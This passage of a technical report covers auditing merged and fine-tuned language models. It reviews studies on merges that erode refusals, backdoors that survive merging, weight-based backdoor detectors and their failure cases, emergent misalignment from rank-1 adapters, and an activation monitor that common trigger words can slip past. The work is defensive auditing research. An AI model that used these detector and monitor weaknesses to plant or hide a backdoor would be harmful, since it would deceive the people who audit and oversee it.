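The results for BERT, an early language model, were much weaker. Moayedikia merged BERT fine-tunes in pairs with four methods and estimated the curvature from statistics that the training software already kept. Over 240 evaluations, the predicted and observed losses had an average rank correlation of 0.30, while the plain squared distance ‖d‖² reached 0.39. In 73 evaluations the merge had a lower validation loss than the parent, which the quadratic model cannot represent. The poor result may come from a crude curvature estimate or from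 a failure of the quadratic model, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

Even an accurate bound of this kind would limit only the average loss over a task's data, so it could allow a large change on a rare prompt. If the answer to one prompt in 100,000 changes and its loss rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.0001. An auditor could apply the same expansion to a single prompt, but would have to know which prompt to choose. Even then, ε might be large, because fine-tuning does not minimize the loss on every prompt.

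### How often merges of public models work

Developers often merge whatever fine-tunes they can find, with no guarantee that the parents' purposes are compatible. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested this practice on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each base model, they took 12 public fine-tunes and merged 15 random subsets of each size from two to ten, as well as the full set of 12. They scored the merges on 16 standard accuracy benchmarks. The table shows the share of merges that beat the base model and the mean change in accuracy, in points.

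| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (linear merge) | 49% (−0.02) | 88% (+0.50) | 100% (+1.02) |
| TIES | 78% (+0.11) | 85% (+0.14) | 75% (+0.13) |
| Model Stock | 53% (+0.02) | 77% (+0.06) | 100% (+0.13) |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% (−4.52) | 58% (−2.55) | 100% (+1.07) |
| TSV-Merge | 22% (−1.41) | 22% (−1.75) | 0% (−2.36) |
| Iso-C | 33% (−0.47) | 30% (−1.23) | 0% (−5.36) |

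Model Stock pulls the average of the parents back towards the base model. Subspace Boosting, TSV-Merge and Iso-C rework the main directions in which each matrix changes. The column for 12 parents is based on four merges, one per base model.

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base, and the fine-tunes scored 1.11 points below it on average. A linear merge of two was therefore usually better than a typical parent and about as good as the base model. Hitit and colleagues write the linear merge as a sum at full strength but describe it as effectively an average, which fits how close these merges stayed to the base. TSV-Merge and Iso-C did worst, and they moved the weights much further, often by a norm of 100 to 300, while the other methods mostly stayed below 50. Distance also mattered in Moayedikia's BERT experiment.

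The study also compares linear merges with the best single fine-tune of each base model, and reports that merges of four or more fine-tunes usually beat it, except on the larger Llama model. These figures need caution because, in the same comparison, 75 percent of the smaller Qwen model's single fine-tunes beat the one labelled best, when by definition none should.

Accuracy on a single benchmark can change much more than the average. When Hitit and colleagues merged all 12 fine-tunes of the smaller Llama model with Iso-C, mean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, yet accuracy on one of the 16 benchmarks, PROST, rose by 13 percent. The study gives a developer some reason to expect an averaged merge to stay competent (Aharon and colleagues found larger losses in their full-strength merges). But none of the 16 benchmarks tests for refusals or planted behaviours, so the study doesn't show what happens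 to the behaviours that a safety audit is mainly about.

### Misaligned parents and lost refusals

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on the parents' misalignment along with their expertise. They measured safety by having a classifier judge the merged models' answers to fixed prompts. To remedy the problem, they included safety examples in the data that some merging methods use to tune a merge, so that the tuning treats alignment as one more skill to preserve.

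Later work found that the damage depends on which parent is added and on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 models from three aligned chat models. They added either a mathematics adapter or an uncensored fine-tune to each, using four methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, and counted how many of 400 harmful requests each resulting model answered. Every model contained only one added task vector, so the experiment measured the separate effect E_A at several strengths, and there was no interaction to measure.

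| Chat model | Before | With the mathematics adapter | With the uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | below 20%, at lowest 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | below 17%, at lowest 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% (both additions) | 51–65% (both additions) |

On Qwen and Llama, the harm from the uncensored fine-tune grew steadily with its coefficient. The mathematics adapter appeared to improve safety, but mostly because of how the judges scored requests about copyrighted text. On Mistral, which already answered nearly half of the requests, even the mathematics adapter made the merged model less safe. An audit that finds a mathematics adapter harmless on one base therefore does not show that it is harmless on another. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other, so the choice of parent and base mattered far more here than the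 choice of method.

Reducing a parent's strength can also remove safety training while leaving knowledge in place. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a test that moved two chat models back towards their pre-trained bases in steps. Their safety scores on a toxicity test fell to about the level of the base model, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. This resembles the case of the chemistry model and the cooking assistant, but without a second parent. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model. Its two tests are broadly consistent with that, but the arithmetic of mixing does not guarantee it, because a mixture can score lower than both of the models it combines.

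Merging can also make a model safer. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, interpolated between the weight changes of a specialist model and those of safety training, and obtained safer specialists that kept their usefulness. *SafeMERGE* mixes in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted from safe behaviour. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a merge is less safe than its riskier parent or as safe as its safer one.

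### Two safety behaviours in one merge

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-parent merge and published the parents' scores alongside the merged results. They made the parents by fine-tuning one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and another to refuse adversarial requests. The parents' task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). The merges gave each parent a weight of 0.5.

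If every score changed linearly with the coefficients and there were no interaction, a linear merge at 0.5 and 0.5 would score the mean of its parents. The fifth column gives that prediction.

| Test | Base | Grading parent | Refusing parent | Mean of parents | Linear merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades harm correctly | 0.3% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Refuses adversarial requests | 28.7% | 0.8% | 88.0% | 44.4% | 81.1% |
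| Answers harmless requests | 92.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 86.9% | 81.0% |

The prediction was 26 points too high for grading and 37 points too low for refusals. Spherical interpolation gave nearly the same results as the linear merge, while models merged with TIES and DARE-TIES graded with less than 1 percent accuracy. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25 percent, so these models probably often gave no grade, perhaps because they refused.

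Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to size. The refusing parent was trained on far more examples, and its task vector was four to five times longer in every layer. When they retrained that parent on the same number of examples as the other, grading still reached at most 10.5 percent under three of the methods. It reached 20 percent under DARE-TIES, but refusals fell to 29.2 percent. An auditor who has only the files can compare the lengths of the task vectors before running any test. A large difference is a reason to check first the behaviour of the parent with the shorter vector.

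The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from interaction between the parents, because nobody tested the grading parent alone at half strength. It may lose most of its skill at that strength even without the refusing parent merged in.

Another measurement suggests that the merged models also work differently from their parents internally. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and this model has 104. The researchers searched for the smallest set of heads that each model needed to keep its performance. The linear merge needed 8 heads that neither parent had needed. The search finds one workable set out of possibly many, so the exact heads mean little, but the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation of a parent's internals still holds after merging. The study covers one pair of parents and one small base model.

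Refusal rates can also miss behaviour that falls between refusal and compliance. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that formally refuse a harmful request and then describe at length what people typically do in such situations. A scorer that looks for a refusal would count these responses as safe.

### Planted behaviours

Merging weakens an inherited backdoor but does not always disable it. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, two of which contained planted backdoors. Merging weakened the backdoors, but even with the best merging technique, images with a trigger still produced the planted answer more than 70 percent of the time on the two affected tasks and more than 35 percent of the time across all six. The rate also rose on a task whose parent was clean. Yang and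 colleagues suggest that the backdoor had altered weights that all the tasks share. Their merging method lowered the rates by 2 to 10 points and reduced accuracy by about 1 percent. These experiments did not include language models.

The log-odds described earlier help explain why some planted behaviours persist and others fade. Suppose a trigger gives the planted answer log-odds of −4 in the base model, +8 in one parent and +4 in another. The parents then give that answer 99.97 and 98 percent of the time. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, adding half of the first parent's task vector to the base model gives log-odds of +2, or 88 percent, while adding half of the second's gives 0, or 50 percent. A success rate near 100 percent in a parent is therefore a poor guide to what a merged model will do.

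*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that merging two models that each pass a safety test can produce a model that answers harmful requests both parents would refuse.

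## What do the size, rank and location of a weight change reveal?

The difference between two weight files consists of billions of numbers, so an auditor has to summarise it. The usual summaries describe how large the change is, how many independent directions it has, and which matrices contain it.

### Norm, rank and singular values

The norm defined earlier is called the Frobenius norm when it is applied to a matrix. Two weight changes with the same Frobenius norm can affect a model very differently. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has norm √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, and so does the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Adding the first to a weight matrix doesn't change the output for the input (2, −1) or its multiples, and it moves the output for every other input along the single direction (1, 2). Adding the second changes the output for every non-zero input and can move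 it in any direction.

The rank is the number of independent output directions, which is 1 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and 2 for the other. The singular value decomposition gives more detail. It writes a change ΔW as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, called its singular value. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

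Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. Spectral entropy accounts for their relative sizes. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ, which is 0 when only one singular value is nonzero and highest when all are equal. The effective rank, exp(H), converts this to a number of directions.

| Rows of the matrix | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Rank | Spectral entropy | Effective rank |
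|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 5.0 | 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (4.9, 0), (0, 1) | 5.0 | 4.9, 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| (3, 0), (0, 4) | 5.0 | 4, 3 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.98 |

Definitions vary between papers. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) also uses the stable rank, which is the squared norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. The matrix in the middle row has a stable rank of 1.04, compared with an effective rank of 1.58.

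### Why the product of B and A matters

Many different pairs of the LoRA matrices B and A give the same product. The column (1, 2) times the row (1, 2) gives the first matrix in the table, and so does the column (10, 20) times the row (0.1, 0.2). B's norm is ten times larger in the second pair, but the model is the same. If an auditor measures B and A separately, the results therefore depend partly on which pair the file stores.

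The calculation should also include the scaling factor α/r. For an adapter with rank 1 and α = 256, the norm of B·A alone is 256 times too small.

An auditor can compute the singular values of B·A without multiplying out the full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which would be slow to do for every part of a large model. A QR decomposition splits B into Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A·R_A, so B·A equals Q_B·(R_B·R_Aᵀ)·Q_Aᵀ. The columns of Q_B and Q_A are perpendicular and have length 1, so the small matrix R_B·R_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as B·A. For a rank-16 adapter, this small matrix is 16 × 16.

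### What merging does to these numbers

The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. A linear merge of two rank-16 adapters therefore produces a weight change of rank at most 32, whereas a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have rank up to 4,096. The merged change is the product of a 4,096 × 32 matrix (the two B matrices side by side) and a 32 × 4,096 matrix (the two A matrices stacked), so the QR shortcut still works.

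The number of sizeable singular values can show that a merge recipe is mislabelled. With two rank-16 adapters, averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, the mistake described in the opening section, gives a change of rank at most 16, whereas averaging the products usually gives rank 32. If the auditor finds 48 sizeable singular values in a declared merge of two such adapters, the file contains something other than those adapters. An auditor who recovers the change by subtracting the base model from a rounded file will also find many small singular values caused by rounding, and has to count only those that are clearly larger than the rest.

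Coefficients rescale the norm, and the angle between the parents' changes matters as well:

‖λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂‖² = λ₁²‖ΔW₁‖² + λ₂²‖ΔW₂‖² + 2λ₁λ₂⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩

If both parents' weight changes have norm 5 and both merging coefficients are 0.5, the merged change has norm 5 when the parents' changes are identical, about 3.5 when they are orthogonal and 0 when they are opposite.

DARE and TIES break the low-rank structure because they set individual entries to zero. Suppose DARE, with a drop rate of 0.5, zeroes the upper-right entry of the rank-1 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and doubles the others. The result has rows (2, 0) and (4, 8) and rank 2. In a large matrix, the same operation usually gives a change of full or nearly full rank, so the limit of 32 no longer applies.

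Merging can also hide a suspicious pattern. Suppose a backdoored adapter changes a matrix in one direction, with a singular value of 5, and a harmless adapter has sixteen singular values of 2 in unrelated directions. The backdoored adapter stands out because its effective rank is 1. Scaling each adapter by 0.5 and adding them gives one singular value of 2.5 and sixteen of 1. The merge's effective rank is 16.3, close to the harmless adapter's 16. The backdoor's direction is still there and has the largest singular value in this artificial case, but real adapters have uneven singular values, among which 2.5 might not stand out. An auditor should therefore calculate these statistics on each adapter before the merge.

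### Mapping the change by layer and module

Taking the same measurements for each matrix shows where a change is. Larger matrices have larger norms for the same typical change, so *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) divides each norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change in one weight. This is 0.001 for both a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with norm 4.1 and a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix with norm 8.2.

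A useful map of a merge records the scaled size of each parent's change to each matrix and the cosine similarity between the two changes. Suppose the chemistry model's refusal training changed the middle layers by 0.001 per weight after scaling, and the cooking assistant's training changed them by 0.005, with a negative cosine similarity. The cooking assistant's larger change would then partly reverse the refusal training, so the auditor would have a reason to test refusals early and to start any comparison of activations in those layers. A map with no overlap would be weaker evidence that the refusal training survived, because changes in different layers can also interact.

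Lelle's experiments show how far such a map can be trusted. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a model follow instructions its operator didn't approve. Some of the adapters had a backdoor that made them label an attack as harmless when it began with a particular phrase. Each layer of the models has four attention matrices and three matrices in the MLP block, which processes each token separately. On the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, the backdoored adapters had norms 1.9 to 2.9 percent higher than clean ones in the MLP matrices, but only 0.4 to 1.4 percent higher in the attention matrices. The largest increase was in the MLP matrix called the "gate".

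Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter on 30 inputs containing the trigger, each time replacing the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the backdoor worked on 73 percent of the inputs. Replacing the gate matrix's outputs lowered this to 10 percent in the most effective group of layers. Replacing those of the "down" matrix, which had grown least of the three MLP matrices, lowered it to 3 percent. Replacing those of the value matrix, one of the attention matrices, never lowered it below 47 percent. The map had therefore shown the right kind of block but misranked the matrices within it. The test used only one clean and one backdoored adapter, neither of them merged. To find out what a change does in a given matrix, an auditor has to look at its singular directions as well as their strengths.

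### Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

Several groups have tried to recognise a backdoored adapter from these statistics alone, without running the model or knowing the trigger. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a library of harmless and backdoored adapters, and an early detector of this kind, which takes the raw weight changes as input. Two studies from 2026 use a few summary statistics instead.

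Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a matched collection of adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The harmless comparison set had 400 adapters per model, 50 from each of eight public datasets, including school mathematics, code and film reviews. Another 100 adapters had a backdoor that responded to either a rare token or the phrase "Important update:", and 1 to 5 percent of their training examples were poisoned. All the adapters had rank 16 and changed the attention matrices of layer 21.

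The researchers computed five statistics for each of the four matrices: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries dominate. A logistic regression combined these 20 numbers into one score. For each model, it correctly classified all 50 new harmless adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones.

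The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6 percent, which would mean up to 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000. The new adapters also came from datasets and triggers that were also used to train the detector. How easily the two groups could be told apart depended heavily on which layer was changed. On the researchers' combined measure of this, adapters at layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74, while those at layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07.

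Lelle's comparison set was much smaller and more uniform. It had four clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all trained for the same prompt-injection task with different random seeds, and 30 backdoored ones trained for that task with 15 to 24 poisoned examples added. Lelle computed 19 statistics from the 196 matrices that each adapter changed. The one that best separated the two groups was the standard deviation of the size-adjusted norms across those matrices, which was higher in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one. The margin was narrow, with clean adapters ranging from 1.024 to 1.052 and backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴.

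The two studies disagree about which statistics best detect a backdoor. Lelle found that norms worked best and that most measures of spectral concentration were close to useless, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the norm the weakest of their five statistics on all three models. The comparison sets probably explain much of this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters for eight different tasks, which differ in size for ordinary reasons, and this variation hides the small increase from a backdoor. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, so the increase was easier to see. An auditor may therefore mistake an unusual task for a backdoor if the harmless adapters used for comparison were trained on different tasks from the adapter under audit.

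The results also changed from one base model to the next. The table gives Lelle's figures as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
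| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7-billion-weight model, none of the 19 statistics scored above 0.70, and the best detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when no false alarms were allowed. Changing the random seed altered the norms more than the poisoning did. The perfect score for Llama is weak evidence. With only three backdoored and three clean adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank all the backdoored ones higher one time in twenty, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

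Pitzalis and colleagues re-tested the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on Llama-2-7B adapters from PADBench, using five statistics instead of the original 20. They trained each detector on three kinds of backdoor and tested it on a fourth. The five-statistic method had an average AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing. *PEFTGuard* reached 0.84, although its training stopped at a 24-hour limit. Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, which computes its statistics separately for each attention head, reached 0.94.

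The five-statistic method also did poorly on familiar attacks. In a separate test, it scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three kinds of backdoor it had been trained on, so it seems not to suit this library at all. This may be partly because PADBench includes only two of the four attention matrices. In a test with more varied training data, Pitzalis and colleagues' detector scored only 0.64 on an attack that poisons instruction-following data in an unfamiliar style. Neither they nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested an attacker who shapes an adapter to look harmless to the detector.

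These three studies tested separate adapters and report no results for merged weights, where their detectors would probably work less well. Lelle's best statistic grows in proportion to the weight change, so a merge coefficient of 0.5 would reduce even the highest backdoored score from 1.119 to 0.56, far below the clean adapters' maximum of 1.052, though the backdoor might still work. The right threshold also depends on rank. The cut-off from the rank-16 adapters missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32. An auditor using such a detector should run it on each parent at full strength, with a comparison set for the same base model and rank.

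### Small changes and large effects

A low-rank change to one part of a model can affect its behavior broadly, so low rank alone doesn't justify a light review. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. As *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes, Turner and colleagues produced it with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank a change can have. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter contains only 8,192 numbers.

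Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. Misaligned answers again appeared with the rank-1 adapter. A few examples of good advice at first seemed to stop the misaligned answers almost at once and keep them from returning, but this effect turned out to depend largely on the good answers being longer than the bad ones. The researchers also could not reproduce a sudden turn in the adapter's weights that reliably coincided with the change in behaviour, so an auditor should not rely on finding one.

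The rank-1 adapter had α = 256, so the product of its two matrices was multiplied by α/r = 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapter in the same study. The experiment therefore shows that low rank does not imply low risk, but it does not show that a change with a small norm can be equally harmful.

Higher rank can even coincide with less misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank and counted misaligned answers to general questions. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4 percent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3 percent. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too few directions to learn the narrow task alone, so training relies on a general tendency to misbehave that already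 exists in the model. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. High-rank changes are not necessarily safe either, since full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice gave about 22 percent. All of these results come from one model family, some from a single training run, and none from a merged model.

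The evidence on norm is less direct. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments, full fine-tuning shifted the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, yet produced far fewer misaligned answers. When they penalised full fine-tuning for moving the weights away from their starting point, the model lost the narrow habit of writing insecure code, and broad misalignment stayed near zero. But misalignment had also been near zero without the penalty, so the test could not show whether a smaller norm makes a misaligned model safer. Lelle's 7-billion-weight adapters provide clearer evidence against relying on the norm. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96 percent of the time, although the poisoning altered the adapters' norms less than a new random seed would. A backdoored adapter can therefore have almost the same norm as a clean one but differ in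 the direction of the weight change, which the norm does not measure.

A large norm is an equally poor sign that a change is harmful. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, the refusing parent had a long task vector, probably because its training set was larger. Lelle's clean rank-32 adapters all scored between 1.255 and 1.281 on the statistic that worked best at rank 16, higher than any of the 30 backdoored rank-16 adapters.

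## Can the directions in a weight difference be read as behaviour?

An auditor can compare the directions of a weight change with a model's activations during real conversations, or translate them straight into words.

### What the singular directions mean

The residual stream is the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer for each token. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, only the output matrix of the attention block and the "down" matrix of the MLP block do the adding. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls these two matrices writers, and calls the matrices that take the residual stream as input, such as the query, key, value and gate matrices, readers.

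If m is the list of hidden values that a writer receives, the rank-1 pieces of its change together add an extra

ΔW·m = Σ σᵢ·(vᵢ·m)·uᵢ

to the residual stream. A piece's input direction vᵢ, or right singular direction, is the pattern of hidden values that activates it, and vᵢ·m measures how well the current values match. Its output direction uᵢ, or left singular direction, is what the piece then adds. With σ = 5 and a match of 0.2, the piece adds a vector of length 1 along u. With a match of 0 it adds nothing.

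Auditors compare the writers because a writer's left directions lie in the residual stream, which all layers share. A reader's left directions lie among the hidden units of its own block, where they can't be matched to words. But comparing the writers misses any fine-tune that changes only readers. For example, it would miss the GPT-3 adapters of Hu and colleagues, which changed only the query and value matrices.

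The way training changes weights partly explains why strong directions should correspond to learned behaviours. Each training step changes a matrix by the product of an error signal and the matrix's input. If every step has the same input, the total change has rank 1. A behaviour repeated often in fine-tuning should therefore leave a strong direction, but real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so there is no guarantee of one direction per behaviour.

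### Watch the Weights

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model. For each of the two writer matrices in a layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the 20 strongest left directions of the difference. This gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,160 for a 32-layer model, because the last three layers are left out.

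The monitor then computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at every token of ordinary traffic. For each direction, it stores the lowest and highest values so far as the normal range, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. If any token's similarity in a new input falls outside the range by more than 0.01, the monitor flags the input and then widens the range to include that value.

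False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this limit is 5 percent, or 10 percent with separate ranges for the user and the model. The measured rates were far lower, probably because one odd input tends to set several extremes at once.

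Zhong and Raghunathan learned the ranges from two public chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat. They tested only single fine-tunes. Some had backdoors that switch off refusals, and others were "unlearned", meaning their developers had trained them to forget a topic or to stop producing harmful content.

| Models | What the monitor should flag | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
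| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | Trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | Trigger | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word or two together | Trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | Trigger | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | Trigger | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearning | Questions about the books | 91% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
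| Circuit Breaker | Harmful requests | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper's summary gives 93 to 100 percent for all nine backdoor set-ups, but its results include a figure of 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary chats and so had already widened the ranges. They then retrained the model with three rare words. The monitor caught more of the triggers before the model began to answer (53 percent instead of 27), but the total after the answer rose only to 70 percent, so common trigger words are not the whole explanation.

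The fully fine-tuned models also show that a flag does not prove that a backdoor works. Their backdoors matured at around step 250 of training, but for triggers of one word or two words together, the monitor already caught every triggered prompt at step 100. It was detecting that the model had learned something about the trigger, which did not yet reliably affect the model's behaviour.

There is better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from Zephyr-RMU's activations while it answered questions. On a test of hazardous biology, the model scored 63.7 percent before unlearning and 31.2 percent after it. Removing the directions raised the score to 56.2 percent. They had narrowed the ranges for this, which raised false alarms to 8.5 percent. The same method mostly failed on the Harry Potter model, which recovered the title of the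 series but attributed it to R.L. Stine.

The five models from poisoned reinforcement learning are the closest of these to a merge, because each had learned both to refuse harmful requests and to obey a trigger. A simpler monitor that measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's caught 12 to 97 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39 to 85 percent of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had moved those activations too. Separate directions can distinguish the two causes. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who kept only the top four would have missed it.

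### What the directions showed in commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own base model. They ran a million chats through each and collected those at the extremes of every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten chats from each extreme in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

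Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, 2 for Llama and 1 for OLMo. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The method correctly identified Qwen's emoji habit, but the number of directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji, since OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emoji about four times as often. Summaries mentioning mathematics were most common for Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and OLMo's published training data contained such prompts in roughly one example in a thousand.

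The same data show that the method can miss topics. Political content made up 2 to 4 percent of the OLMo examples that the researchers sampled, yet no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that training on a topic need not change behaviour. Summarising also loses information. At one extreme of a Llama direction, two of the ten chats were about Chinese political ideology and the rest were unrelated, so the short summary described only where the text had been cut off. An auditor should use a summary to choose behavioural tests, and should not assume that behaviour on a topic is unchanged because no summary mentions it.

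### Monitoring a model in use and auditing it before release

The detection rates in the table are for monitoring a model in use. When a user types a trigger the monitor has never seen, the activations leave their normal range, and an operator can block the request. Before release there is no such user, so the auditor can only study the most extreme activations in whatever traffic is available. Zhong and Raghunathan state that such an audit cannot find a backdoor if no chat in the traffic contains its trigger. A detection rate of 100 percent in use therefore does not measure the chance of finding the backdoor before release.

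A common trigger, by contrast, may appear in the auditor's traffic, where someone could notice it, but a monitor that learned its ranges from the same traffic will not flag it. Since the monitor widens its range after each flag, a trigger that is flagged once may pass the next time. An operator should review flagged inputs before they change the ranges.

### Turning a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the directions themselves, so they don't need traffic. At the end of a language model, a normalisation step and a large matrix, W_U, turn the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a direction from an earlier layer, and sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens that the direction promotes. A singular direction has no fixed sign, because σ·u·vᵀ equals σ·(−u)·(−v)ᵀ, so the researchers decode both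 u and −u.

The logit lens treats the direction as if it reached the end of the model unchanged, although every later layer can rotate, amplify or mix it. For example, suppose a residual stream has two entries, and the final step turns (1, 0) into "whale" and (0, 1) into "bank". If a middle layer adds (0, 1), the logit lens gives "bank". But if the later layers swap the two entries, the model becomes more likely to write "whale".

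A Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change, and here it records how much each entry of the final residual stream changes when each entry at layer ℓ changes slightly. The lens adds up the effects on the current and later tokens. Because the values depend on the text, it also averages them over many ordinary passages to get one matrix J per layer. The auditor then decodes J·u instead of u. In the example, J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which decodes to "whale".

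Petrowitsch and colleagues also use a less noisy version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It averages the Jacobians within eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal the unstated intermediate step in simple questions. In a Qwen3.5-4B model with a backdoor that made it talk about whales, the combined list from the logit lens began with fragments such as "for", "s" and "v", while the J++-lens list began with "whale".

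Fitting a Jacobian lens is slow because each passage requires one backward pass for every entry of the residual stream. But the fit uses only the base model and ordinary text, so an auditor can do it once and reuse the matrices for every derivative of that base. Reading a direction then takes one extra matrix multiplication. Reusing the matrices is an approximation, since the lens describes the base model's later layers and the derivative's may differ.

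The readers can be useful too, because their right directions lie in the residual stream and indicate what the fine-tune learned to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these directions with the model's internal vector for each word in the vocabulary. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger "BadMagic" ranked first. It also ranked first in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so an auditor still has to add each candidate word to prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

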